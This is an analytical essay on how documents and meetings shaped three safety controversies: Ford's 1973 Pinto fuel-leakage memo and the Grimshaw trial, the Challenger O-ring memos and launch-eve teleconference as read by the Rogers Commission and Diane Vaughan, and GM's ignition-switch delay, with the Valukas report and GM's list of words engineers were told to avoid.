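Ford introduced the Pinto in 1970 to compete with Volkswagen and the Japanese manufacturers for small-car buyers. The fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, close to the bumper, and in some rear-end collisions it ruptured and the car caught fire. Many people believe that Ford calculated in advance that letting customers burn would be cheaper than fitting an $11 part. They usually cite a seven-page memo written in 1973 by two Ford employees, Grush and Saunby, titled "Fatalities Associated with Crash-Induced Fuel Leakage and Fires".

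Grush and Saunby wrote their memo for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates car safety, whereas Boeing's employees wrote their notorious messages for each other. Ford submitted the memo to support its objections to a proposed rule. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reproduces the table in which Grush and Saunby compared the value of preventing burns with the cost of changing the vehicles.

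| Item | Number | Dollars each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| Cars to change | 11 million | $11 | $121.0 million |
| Light trucks to change | 1.5 million | $11 | $16.5 million |
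| **Total cost** | | | **$137.5 million** |

The cost was almost 2.8 times the benefit. The two would have balanced if the change had cost less than $4 a vehicle, or if a life had been valued at about $690,000.

### The first reading, in 1977

Lawyers suing Ford gave the journalist Mark Dowie a copy of the memo before their case came to trial, and his Mother Jones article *Pinto Madness* (1977) made it famous. Dowie wrote that Ford had waited eight years to improve the Pinto's tank because an internal analysis that put a dollar value on life "said it wasn't profitable to make the changes sooner". The memo's table seemed self-explanatory, as Forkner's line about lying to regulators did.

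The table's heading refers to the "Static Rollover Test", in which testers turn a vehicle onto its side and roof and measure how much fuel leaks. Dowie's article was about cars struck from behind. To connect the two, he wrote in brackets that the $11 change that would have protected tanks in rollovers would also have protected them in rear-end collisions, but he cited no test or document for this. The magazine printed the heading with the figures, so a careful reader could have noticed the mismatch at the time.

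The $49.5 million was an estimate of what society would gain from fewer burns, and Ford would have received none of it. Grush and Saunby did not estimate what the company might pay in lawsuits, although people often describe the memo as a comparison of repair and settlement costs. Dowie separately wrote that company accountants had found it cheaper to pay victims than to retool the assembly lines and equip each car, but he did not identify a document containing the calculation.

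The figure of 12.5 million vehicles was one year's American sales by all manufacturers. Dowie put Pinto production at half a million a year, or 4 percent of that total. If rollover fires had been spread evenly across all vehicles, which nobody had established, Pintos would have accounted for about seven of the 180 deaths.

The memo's value for a life came from the regulator, NHTSA, which in 1972 had put the cost of a traffic death at $200,725. Ford rounded the figure down. Dowie reported its source too, but wrote that the car industry had pressed the agency to produce a figure. If so, Ford shared responsibility for the method. Even then, Ford's use of the agency's own number in a submission to the agency reveals little about how its engineers thought when they designed the Pinto. Ford chose arguments that it expected officials to accept, and it made this one about three years after Pinto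 production began.

Dowie's criticism of the inputs holds up better than his account of the memo's purpose. Grush and Saunby assumed one serious burn injury for every death, but Andrew McGuire of the Northern California Burn Center estimated ten burn injuries per death. With 1,800 injuries at $67,000 each, the benefit rises to about $158 million, more than the cost. The true total is uncertain because McGuire's ratio may include burns too slight to justify $67,000. Still, Ford's conclusion depended on an assumption that a specialist disputed. Dowie also objected to the $11 cost per vehicle, noting that a rubber bladder for the tank cost $5.08. That change alone would not have reversed the result, because 12.5 million bladders would still have cost $63.5 million.

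### What the Grimshaw jury saw

The lawsuit that brought out the memo arose from a crash in May 1972. Lilly Gray's six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and a Ford Galaxie hit it from behind at between 28 and 37 miles per hour. Gray died of her burns. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns to his face and body. In February 1978, after a six-month trial, a jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages on top of compensation for his injuries. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million.

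The jury reached its verdict without the memo in evidence. Ford told the appeal court that the trial judge had excluded it, and Tamura (1981), writing for that court in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*, did not dispute this. Ford complained that one of Grimshaw's lawyers had nevertheless told jurors there was "plenty of documentation" of Ford's cost-benefit analyses. Tamura answered that other documents showed Ford delaying safety features because of cost. The trial judge had also allowed Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash-testing programme, to testify that the company weighed life and limb against savings. Some jurors may still have read about the memo, which Mother Jones had published about five months before the verdict.

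The evidence about the car itself came largely from Ford's own crash tests. When a moving barrier struck prototypes from behind at 21 miles per hour, the impact pushed the fuel tank forward and punctured it. In a test of a production Pinto at the same speed, the filler neck tore away and a bolt head on the rear axle's differential housing pierced the tank. In at least one test, fuel entered the driver's compartment. Ford ran the tests partly to see whether the Pinto could meet a proposed federal standard. The rule then in force covered only frontal impacts, so the failures did not make the car illegal to sell.

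Modified cars did better. Tanks with rubber bladders did not leak at 21 miles per hour, a Pinto with two added structural members passed at 20, and vehicles with the tank above the axle passed at 31. The jury also heard what such changes would have cost per car:

- a shield between the tank and the differential housing, $2.35
- a smooth differential housing, $2.10
- side members and cross members to stiffen the rear, $4.20 together
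- a stronger bumper, $2.60
- eight more inches of crush space, $6.40

Together, all of these except the shield cost $15.30 and would have made the tank safe when a car the size of the Galaxie hit it at 34 to 38 miles per hour. Gray's car might well have withstood the crash with them. The memo's $11 was for a different change to a different set of vehicles.

Copp testified that senior managers knew the test results and went ahead to save money. Ford attacked his credibility, claiming that it had dismissed him for absences and poor work, while Copp said the company had forced him out for speaking up about safety. But Copp's successor, Kennedy, whom Ford called as an expert, supported his account of what managers knew by admitting that the results had gone up the chain of command.

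The famous memo is less damaging than a report that Ford engineers presented in April 1971 to a product review meeting chaired by a vice president. The report covered nearly all of Ford's cars, including the Pinto, and recommended waiting until 1976 to install bladders or "flak suits" (protective covers for the tank), at $4 to $8 a car. The expected saving is $20.9 million in the body of the appeal opinion but $10.9 million in its extract from the report. Ford built Gray's car six months after the meeting. The engineers had a technical reason to wait, since they hoped further tests would show that a stronger rear structure was enough. But they also told executives that delay would save money, and the executives put off the work.

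Tamura concluded that the evidence showed an "institutional mentality" of "callous indifference to public safety". This is a judgment about Ford's culture as well as the car, but the court had to resolve every conflict in the evidence in favour of the side that had won. The opinion therefore establishes that a reasonable jury could have seen Ford this way, though another jury might not have.

The trial judge also excluded evidence that might have helped Ford. The company wanted to use accident records from Washington State to show that Pintos were no more likely than other cars to burn their occupants. The judge ruled that the records proved little, could prejudice or confuse the jury, and would take up too much time. The appeal court upheld the ruling, noting that the records covered few Pinto fires, came from field reports of doubtful reliability, and included later, modified models. Ford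 also complained that it had not been allowed to show that its chief light car engineer bought a Pinto for his family when the model came out, but the appeal court found no record that Ford had offered this evidence. If true, the purchase would suggest that at least one senior engineer did not consider the car a fire hazard.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety ran crash tests that provide evidence independent of Ford and the courtroom. In 1973 it drove a Datsun into a parked Pinto at 38.5 miles per hour, and the differential housing tore the tank so badly that it leaked more than a quart of fuel a minute. A Chevrolet Vega also leaked after a crash at 39.8 miles per hour, when one of its own brackets pierced the tank. So the Pinto was not the only small American car with this kind of weakness, although a full-size Plymouth hit the Vega, and it was much heavier than the Datsun. The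 results support the jury's finding about the tank, but they cannot show what Ford's managers knew.

In 1980 a second jury, in Indiana, acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over the deaths of three teenagers in another Pinto. The law professor Richard Epstein wrote that hostile publicity had stirred up strong feeling before the trial, and that Ford had the trial moved about fifty miles because of local prejudice. The case concerned a different crash and a criminal charge with a higher standard of proof, so the acquittal does not undermine the verdict for Grimshaw.

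### Schwartz on the myth

Gary Schwartz, a product liability specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the most influential challenge to the popular story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). He argued that the story rested on several factual errors. One was the belief that the memo compared the cost of repairing Pintos with Ford's likely bill for lawsuits. Another was the number of deaths, which Dowie had conservatively estimated at 500 and thought might be as high as 900. NHTSA counted 27 deaths in Pinto rear-end fires between 1971 and 1977.

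Schwartz checked NHTSA's count of 27 deaths against a federal database of fatal accidents, which showed 17 such deaths for 1975 to 1977. Since more Pintos were on the road each year, he thought 27 was roughly right. But NHTSA had not tried to determine how many of the 27 people died because of the Pinto's design, and some had probably been in crashes fast enough to rupture any tank. The Center for Auto Safety, which had petitioned for a Pinto recall in 1974, later gave the agency's count as 26 fire deaths in 38 crashes. Although a low Pinto figure helped its argument at the time that a Jeep was worse, the Center had no reason to protect Ford.

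Schwartz also compared the Pinto with other cars. In 1975 and 1976, Pintos made up about 1.9 percent of cars on American roads and were involved in about 1.9 percent of fatal accidents with fire. Their record was worse than that of other small cars in one rare category, fatal rear-end collisions with fire. He accepted that this difference mattered legally but rejected the description of the car as a firetrap.

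Some readers took the correction further than Schwartz did. Overlawyered, a website critical of litigation, recommends his article as the best resource on the case. A columnist for the trade publication WardsAuto corrected an earlier piece after an anonymous Ford manager told him that exploding Pintos were a myth. Schwartz's figures discredit Dowie's death toll and make the Pinto look fairly ordinary for a small car of its time, but they do not change the result of a crash test at 21 miles per hour. The jury had to decide whether Ford knowingly sold a car whose fuel tank it could have protected for a few dollars, and a car with an average overall safety record can still have such a defect.

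### A decision, or a routine outcome?

Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, used original documents and interviews to argue that nobody at Ford ever made a "decision" to market an unsafe vehicle, a question Schwartz's statistics did not address. They thought earlier writers had focused on supposed decision-makers in one company and neglected the industry, the law and the regulators. In their account, the Pinto was the routine outcome of separate units doing their own work. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had reread NASA's records on the Challenger disaster in a similar way.

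Some details of Ford's history fit this account. Engineers distrusted unproven tank designs and considered the crash tests inconclusive. American manufacturers normally put the tank behind the axle in small cars, and federal officials kept changing the proposed rear-impact standard. From 1973, Ford's recall staff received reports of Pintos burning after low-speed collisions. They reviewed the reports twice under their usual procedures and found nothing they thought required action.

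The court's account is harder to reconcile with the claim that no one made a decision. Engineers signed off on components to their supervisors, and approval passed up the company to Lee Iacocca, the executive behind the project. Those at the April 1971 meeting also chose to defer protective equipment. Lee and Ermann argue persuasively that no one consulted a table of deaths and then approved the Pinto, but several managers did approve steps that left the tank exposed. The law can hold a company responsible for those steps even if each looked routine to the people taking them. Routine does not excuse the culture either, because an organization has a serious weakness if a tank punctured at 21 miles per hour prompts no special decision.

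Dowie's interviews are more direct evidence of that culture than the memo. An unnamed engineer told him that safety was "taboo" with Iacocca. Another said that a colleague, Lou Tubben, had invited Ford's engineers and production planners to a presentation on safer tanks in 1971, and that only Tubben and his boss came. These are anonymous recollections from years later, and an engineer named Tubben later testified for Ford in the Grimshaw trial. But Copp similarly testified that, before the car went on sale, two senior engineers had complained to him that management would not change the design if it cost money.

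### Addressee, purpose and scope

The verdict against Ford is defensible, even though the document most people associate with it does not show what they think it does. Readers in 1977 could have avoided the mistake by checking who Ford wrote the memo for, what it was meant to achieve, and which accidents and vehicles it covered. Most of the answers were in Mother Jones, where Dowie reported that Ford's director of automotive safety had attached the memo to a letter to the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, as part of a campaign against new standards. The table's heading mentioned the rollover test, and the number of vehicles it listed was far too large for one model.

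The error persists despite these clues. Dummies' *True Conspiracy the Ford Pinto Memorandum* describes a stolen memo that went to all of Ford's senior management and assumed sales of 11 million Pintos, though Ford built about 3.15 million in total.

Applying the same checks to the April 1971 report strengthens the case against Ford. Executives with power over the design read the report, it was meant to settle when Ford would pay for protection, and it covered the Pinto. The savings would also have gone to Ford, unlike the benefits in the 1973 table.

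## Challenger: memos and a launch-eve meeting, read by a commission and by a sociologist

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters in Utah from steel segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup. At ignition, pressure bent the joint open slightly, and the rings had to spring outwards to keep the gap closed, which cold rubber does slowly. In Thiokol's bench tests in 1985, a ring kept contact with the metal at 100°F, lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and had not regained it after ten minutes at 50°F. The air temperature at launch was 36°F.

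President Reagan appointed a Presidential Commission under William Rogers, a former attorney general, to investigate the Challenger accident. The Commission asked NASA for every document about the boosters, reported in June 1986 and left its evidence in the National Archives. Later readers could check the quoted memos against the original files, which outsiders can't easily do with the records of Boeing or Ford. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent about nine years on these files and reached a different conclusion from the Commission's.

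### Boisjoly's memo and the readiness paperwork

The best-known warning is *Memo from R. M. Boisjoly to R. K. Lund* (1985), dated 31 July. Roger Boisjoly worked on the seals at Thiokol, and Robert Lund was its vice president of engineering. Engineers had recently opened a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the primary ring had never sealed and gas had begun to erode the backup. Boisjoly wrote that if this happened in a field joint, the kind crews assembled at the launch site, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and that failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". He asked Lund to assign a team to the problem.

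Lund formed the team. In Boisjoly's account, published by the Online Ethics Center, an attempt to form one in July had virtually failed, but his July memo "finally got some response", and the team held its first official meeting on 15 August. By October, Boisjoly was complaining that management did not support the team. His colleague Robert Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!" and wrote that only eight to ten engineers were committed to the work. These later records show that managers responded to the July memo, but with too few people and too little urgency. Someone who reads only the memo may think they ignored it.

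Boisjoly's boss stamped the memo "COMPANY PRIVATE", and few people saw it until Boisjoly read it to the Commission in February 1986. The memo is good evidence of what an engineer had told Thiokol's management, but NASA's managers probably had not read it.

NASA's own paperwork was less dramatic. In December 1982 the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, stopped counting the backup ring as a dependable second seal. It reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", meaning one failure could destroy the shuttle. Three months later, senior officials waived the rule that required a backup. After engineers found the damaged nozzle joint in 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, imposed a "launch constraint" and then waived it for six flights in a row.

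Before each launch, contractors and managers certified the shuttle in four levels of readiness reviews. The paperwork for Challenger's last flight was several inches thick and did not mention O-ring problems. Mulloy told the Presidential Commission that this was partly a clerical error, because staff had wrongly marked the problem as closed after Thiokol asked in December to close it. But they made that entry on 23 January, eight days after the main review, so it can't fully explain the omission. Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, drafted the request while his team was still looking for a solution. He said he had done it "because I was asked to do it".

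### A meeting rebuilt from charts, a fax and memory

On 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that forecasters expected a freezing night at the Kennedy Space Center. That evening, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the O-rings by telephone. According to Boisjoly's account at the Online Ethics Center, the engineers had less than an hour to prepare 14 charts. In the last chart, Lund recommended against launching unless the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer, the lowest O-ring temperature of any earlier flight.

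Marshall's managers challenged this. George Hardy, the deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. In Utah, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued again for delay, using a sketch and photographs, and gave up when nobody seemed to listen. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, told Lund "to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers then decided to recommend launch. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, read their reasons to NASA from a handwritten page. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Kilminster signed the recommendation and faxed it.

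Unlike the General Motors meetings at which employees took no notes, this one produced documents at its beginning and end, the charts with the engineers' advice and the fax with the managers' decision. For the discussion in between, the Commission relied on participants' memories, which it began to collect within weeks. It might not have known to ask about the teleconference, because NASA had not told it. According to the Online Ethics Center, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy that night, alerted the Commission.

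The participants disagreed about what speakers meant as well as about the wording. After a preliminary call that afternoon, one Marshall manager believed that Thiokol wanted a delay, while his superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought the company had only raised questions. Just before the break in the evening call, McDonald asked his colleagues to consider Hardy's point that the backup ring would be in position to seal. Hardy took this as support for launching, but McDonald then spent the break arguing with NASA's managers for a delay. A recording would have preserved McDonald's words but probably would not have shown that Hardy had misjudged what McDonald wanted.

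The fax misled people in a different way. Marshall's director, William Lucas, saw it at about five the next morning and heard from his managers that the two organizations had agreed. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. A record of a decision can easily leave out disagreement, and someone who has only that record may assume there was none.

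### The Commission's reading

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also found that Marshall tended to keep serious problems to itself. Four senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Reinartz acknowledged that he had decided not to pass the objections up the management chain.

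The best support for the charge of pressure comes from Lund, who had changed his mind and had every reason to say he did so freely. He testified that Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that its boosters were ready, but this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Boisjoly, who had opposed the decision, independently described the same reversal. The Commission saw a similar pattern in NASA's dealings the next morning with another contractor, Rockwell, which could not say what ice on the launch pad might do to the shuttle. NASA seemed to want proof that launching was unsafe. However, Rockwell's advice was ambiguous, and the ice did not cause the accident.

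The Commission also found a serious error in how people had read the flight data. On the eve of the launch, managers compared the temperatures of only the flights with O-ring damage and saw no pattern, because damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F. Among all flights, including those without damage, field joints had been damaged on three of the twenty at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was less than half a percent. That figure somewhat overstates the case, since the Commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data. Still, leaving out the undamaged flights created a selection effect in the engineering evidence itself, and Thiokol's engineers missed it too. Boisjoly told the meeting that he could not quantify his concern.

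### Vaughan's method

Vaughan was looking for an example of a rule-breaking organization that did not exist to make a profit, and the Commission's main volume seemed to provide one. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how she found in the thirteenth month of her research that this idea was wrong. She had picked the three most controversial apparent rule violations to study closely, and in each case managers had followed NASA's rules.

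She then started over from the underlying records, including more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and about 9,000 pages of transcripts from 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60 percent of the interviewees had never testified in public. She used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the engineering risk assessments for every shuttle launch. As she explained in Davies's *Risk in the rules* (1996), she interviewed NASA staff only after reading documents from the time, because she expected hindsight to distort their memories. She did not interview the five key managers until 1992.

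She first sorted the interviews by topic, as she had in earlier research, but gave this up after a month because it separated statements from the events they described. She then went through the decisions about the boosters in order, from 1977 onwards, identifying who took part in each and comparing what they later said with what they had written at the time. The resulting book, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), covers how people came to accept O-ring damage over nearly a decade, as well as the launch-eve meeting.

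Much of Vaughan's argument depends on what engineers meant by the words they used. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, was astonished to find "acceptable risk" on the booster charts and compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. The Commission had looked only at booster charts, but Vaughan found the phrase on charts for other parts of the shuttle too. She then found a 1981 document, "The Acceptable Risk Process", that explained it. Engineers were supposed to reduce each hazard as far as they could and then state whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The phrase therefore showed that they had completed the procedure, but it was not evidence of either good judgment or bravado.

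The Commission misunderstood the word "waiver" in a similar way. Its members asked Mulloy why he would "waive" a launch constraint, as if he had ignored it. At NASA a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra review, and in Vaughan's account a launch constraint triggered that review. The waivers were documented for every flight, which makes it unlikely that they were meant to hide a breach of the rules.

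Vaughan is less convincing about Boisjoly's memo. She argues that NASA's staff would not have found the word "catastrophe" alarming, because it was an official category for the effects of a failure, and more than 700 shuttle parts belonged to the same category as the boosters. On her reading, the technical sense makes the memo less serious than it looks, whereas at Boeing the technical sense of "catastrophic" made an email more serious. But Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which is not official terminology. And he addressed the memo to Thiokol's management, so NASA's use of the word may not show how its readers understood it.

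Vaughan also accuses the Commission of reporting that the Marshall engineer Leon Ray called the joint design "unacceptable" in 1977, when he had applied the word to making "no change". The Commission's chapter on the history of the joint quotes him correctly, though its introduction refers loosely to engineers who judged the design unacceptable. Ray also drafted a 1979 memo that called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable". Her stronger point is that someone who read only the 1977 document would not know that Ray later joined a team that carried out some of the changes he had proposed.

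### The normalization of deviance

Once the records were in order, Vaughan saw a repeated sequence. Engineers found unexpected damage, treated it as a possible danger, analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. If the next flight returned safely, the decision became a precedent. She called this the normalization of deviance.

The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, but in 1981 a ring eroded by 0.053 inches on the second shuttle flight. Thiokol later calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches and found that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of less than 6 percent. Further tests raised the tolerable figure to 0.125 inches. When an O-ring in the nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches in 1985, engineers blamed an inadequate leak check and increased the test pressure, and flights continued.

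The Commission had already observed that NASA and Thiokol responded to damage by accepting more of it. Vaughan showed why this seemed reasonable to the people involved. Every step had a technical justification, and the engineers who opposed the last launch had produced the charts that justified earlier ones. Before the teleconference, both Ray and Boisjoly had agreed that the boosters were an acceptable risk. Budget and schedule pressure made a redesign hard to justify, and the review system filtered out doubts by reducing day-long arguments at the lowest level to two pages and ten minutes at the top.

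A handful of alarming memos shows none of this. The Commission's members also had the full archive, but only three months to use it, so they relied on briefings from their investigators and searched the documents by computer for names and key words. Those searches would have missed the euphemisms, such as "a bad day", that according to Vaughan staff used when they were really worried. Because the investigators knew the flight had ended in disaster, they were also drawn towards witnesses who could explain bad decisions. Of the fifteen working engineers on the teleconference, the Commission called the seven who had opposed the launch and none of those who had favoured it. Boisjoly had testified that no one in the room in Utah made a single positive statement for launching. He may well have been right, but the engineers' silence hid their disagreement about whether to launch.

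### The participants' objections

Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, and only Boisjoly objected to its argument, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." The others' approval is weak evidence for it, since several of them had borne much of the public blame and she described their conduct as a mistake rather than misconduct.

Boisjoly's complaint is serious because, if the culture produced the decision, it is hard to explain why he, Thompson and McDonald, who were part of that culture, tried to stop the launch. In Motherboard's *How mistakes were made*, McDonald said that refusing to sign the launch recommendation was "the smartest thing I ever did in my lifetime". The night before the launch, he had warned NASA's managers that he would not want to defend it before a board of inquiry. McDonald and Hansen's *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009) presents the accident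 as the result of his superiors and NASA overruling a warning, and Understanding Society's *O-rings and production pressure* (2019) credits the book with a somewhat different picture from Vaughan's.

McDonald's book appeared 23 years after the accident, but he had told the Commission about the board-of-inquiry remark within three weeks of the accident. He had not always dissented, however, and had signed the December 1985 letter asking NASA to close the O-ring problem, while noting that a full solution would take time.

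Whether managers "knowingly" overrode a warning depends on what they are supposed to have known. Thiokol's managers knew that engineers objected, because they were in the same room, and Marshall's managers knew that the contractor had first advised against launching. The evidence that any of them expected the joint to fail is much weaker. Hardy refused to launch without Thiokol's agreement, and NASA often delayed flights, once for two months at the initiative of the same booster engineers. Vaughan makes a good case that the managers sincerely thought the risk acceptable. But she sometimes concludes too quickly that they did nothing wrong because they followed procedure, since people can follow every procedure and still press a contractor to change its advice.

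### Disputes that the archive left open

The most famous remark of the night is Mulloy's: "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy told the Commission that he might have used some of those words while arguing that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule at the last minute. He could not remember when he had said them, but he doubted that they had gone out over the line because, he said, only people at Kennedy recalled hearing them. If he was right, the remark shows his impatience but could not have influenced the managers in Utah. An investigator later asked Mason how the April remark and Hardy's comment had affected him. Mason replied that they had made little difference, but he mentioned only Hardy's words, so it is unclear whether he had heard Mulloy's.

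Participants also disagreed about whether the meeting had been unusual. Hardy testified that it resembled many earlier discussions of flight readiness, while Lund and Boisjoly said that NASA had reversed the normal burden of proof. Vaughan's theory depends on the meeting having been largely routine, because she explains it by the same habits that had governed earlier decisions. She can point out that NASA expected numbers and the engineers had few to offer. But Lund's testimony suggests that managers, besides following a dangerous habit, departed from a protective one, the normal burden of proof.

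Even the claim that nobody broke the rules is open to challenge. According to the Commission's historical chapter, NASA required project managers to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and Marshall had not done so. Yet the Commission also found that no system required all levels of management to consider these constraints. The two statements are compatible if the reporting requirement existed but nobody enforced it. In that case, Mulloy documented his waivers properly, as Vaughan argues, but Marshall did not report the constraints as required.

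Vaughan ended her book by warning that the same organizational pressures could cause another accident, and in February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart as it returned to Earth. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls a NASA employee in tears telling her, "I can't believe we did this again." The investigators of that accident reached conclusions similar to hers, but she acknowledges in *NASA Revisited* that she had joined their staff and written a chapter of their report. Their agreement therefore does not independently confirm her reading of the Challenger files.

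## General Motors' ignition switch: guarded wording and meetings without notes

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began to recall Chevrolet Cobalts and other small cars because the ignition key could turn by itself while the car was moving. The switch resisted turning far less than GM's own specification required, so a knee, a heavy key ring or a pothole could move it from "Run" to "Accessory". This cut the engine, the power steering and the power brakes, and disabled the airbags, so they would not inflate if the driver lost control and crashed. GM at first linked 13 deaths to the defect. Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017) gives later totals of 124 deaths and 275 injuries.

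GM had known about the stalling for about a decade. Anton Valukas, the lawyer who investigated the delay, summarized it for the Senate in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014). A single engineer, Ray DeGiorgio, approved the weak switch. In 2004 and 2005, other engineers knew that Cobalts were stalling on the road, but they did not know that the airbags would fail with the switch in Accessory. They thought a driver could still steer to the roadside, so they classified the stalls as a customer convenience issue and rejected repairs that cost too much.

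In 2006 DeGiorgio authorized a stronger switch but kept the old part number. Investigators spent years wondering why accident data for newer cars looked so different when the switch was apparently the same. DeGiorgio told them he had never changed it. In 2013 an expert working for a dead woman's family took two switches apart and saw that they differed. GM took another ten months to order the recall, which by the end of March 2014 covered 2.19 million vehicles in the United States.

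### An investigation by the company's own law firm

GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, and its board hired Valukas in March 2014. He was chairman of Jenner & Block, the company's outside law firm (Insurance Journal, 2014). His team collected more than 41 million documents, copied the hard drives of top executives, and interviewed more than 230 people. Their findings, *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch* (Valukas, 2014), became public that June. The title page carries a claim of attorney-client privilege. The team had more access than an opponent in a lawsuit would normally get, but the lawyers were working for the company they were investigating, and they chose what to quote from the documents.

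Valukas found incompetence and neglect over 11 years but no deliberate attempt to hide the defect, and said Barra and other top officials had known few details. Jennings and Trautman (2016) argue in *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability* that investigations commissioned by companies typically end with a finding of "no direct evidence", after which managers and boards relax. "It was a cover-up," said Lance Cooper, a lawyer for the family whose expert had compared the switches, in Gardner Web's *Lawyers Say GM Covered Up Ignition-Switch Defect*. He said records GM later produced under a court order contradicted Valukas's report. The records were under seal and he would not describe them, so outsiders could not check his claim.

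Emails described by Insurance Journal in November 2014 show that GM was working with its supplier in mid-December 2013 to get a better switch into production, two months before it told car owners about the defect. The Valukas report does not mention this. A GM team met on 17 December but did not agree to report the defect, according to remarks published by the regulator, NHTSA (2014). The team did not meet again until 31 January. These facts make the last weeks of the delay look worse, but they don't change the history of the preceding decade.

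The report's harshest findings are fairly credible because GM's own lawyers had little reason to invent them. But a company under investigation by prosecutors is safer confessing to incompetence than to concealment. The finding about senior executives deserves more caution, partly because of what Valukas discovered about GM's records. If safety committees kept no minutes, even 41 million documents might not show what an executive had heard. Valukas told the Senate that it was for others to judge the witnesses' credibility and any criminal liability. Federal prosecutors charged GM in September 2015, and the company forfeited $900 million under a deferred prosecution agreement.

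### Committees that left no trace

Some GM employees told Valukas's team that they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. Nobody could name a lawyer who had given this instruction, no lawyer reported giving it, and the team found no document containing it. In a passage that Jennings and Trautman reprint, Valukas calls the supposed instruction an "urban myth" that employees had passed to each other over the years.

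The search was very unlikely to show where the belief came from. Someone who wants colleagues to write less is unlikely to ask them by email, and by 2014 a lawyer who had asked aloud had good reason to claim not to remember. But the belief's origin matters less for judging GM's culture than the fact that people acted on it. It comes close to what Schein called an underlying assumption, because people followed it even though no one could say who had started it.

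Valukas found that the switch problem had passed through an "astonishing" number of committees. Witnesses repeatedly said they had proposed a solution that never got past a committee. His team often could not establish who had sat on a committee, let alone who had made a decision. One witness described the "GM salute", in which people crossed their arms and pointed outwards to show that responsibility belonged to someone else. Barra described the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan and then left with no intention of carrying it out.

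Keeping minutes would not necessarily have solved the problem. Accurate minutes of a meeting that ended in the nod would have recorded agreement, much as Thiokol's fax before the Challenger launch recorded a recommendation without the engineers' dissent. To detect a nod, an investigator has to check whether the agreed work was done.

Poor communication also harmed the safety work. When GM told an employee in 2007 to start tracking crashes in which Cobalt airbags had failed, nobody gave him the earlier work on stalling, and he did not find it. From 2011, some of the people deciding what to do did not know that drivers had died, and they later said they had therefore felt no urgency. Better minutes might have helped, but GM's staff also overlooked existing records, including the company's own service bulletins and a university study that a plaintiff's expert reportedly found on NHTSA's website.

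### The list of words to avoid

In May 2014 GM settled with the regulator for reporting the defect late. It admitted breaking the law and agreed to pay $35 million, the maximum penalty for a related series of violations. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014) includes a GM slide presentation from 31 January 2008 for engineers who worked on car interiors. Most of its 48 slides concern recalls and their causes, but a dozen near the end are about how engineers should write.

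One slide lists "judgment words", 68 by Safety News Alert's count, that engineers should keep out of reports and presentations. News coverage focused on the lurid ones, such as "Kevorkianesque", "rolling sarcophagus", "grenadelike" and "widow-maker", some of which the author later described as an attempt at humour. The list also includes "Titanic", "Hindenburg", "Challenger" and "Corvair-like", after a GM car that the campaigner Ralph Nader had made notorious. Engineers would have found it much harder to do without the ordinary words on the list, such as "bad", "dangerous", "defect", "failure", "problem", "safety" and "serious". Another slide offers substitutes.

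| Instead of | Use |
|---|---|
| Defect | Does not perform to design |
| Problem | Issue, condition, matter |
| Failed | Broke and separated 10 mm |
| Safety | Has potential safety implications |
| Good, bad | Above, below or exceeds specification |

"Broke and separated 10 mm" is better than "failed" because it gives another engineer something to measure. But "does not perform to design" is a poor substitute for "defect", since a part can perform exactly as designed and still be dangerous. Once a manufacturer determines that a car has a safety-related defect, the law gives it five working days to notify NHTSA. Engineers who avoided both "safety" and "defect" would find it hard to tell their managers plainly that this point had arrived. That result is foreseeable, though the slides do not show that the trainers intended it.

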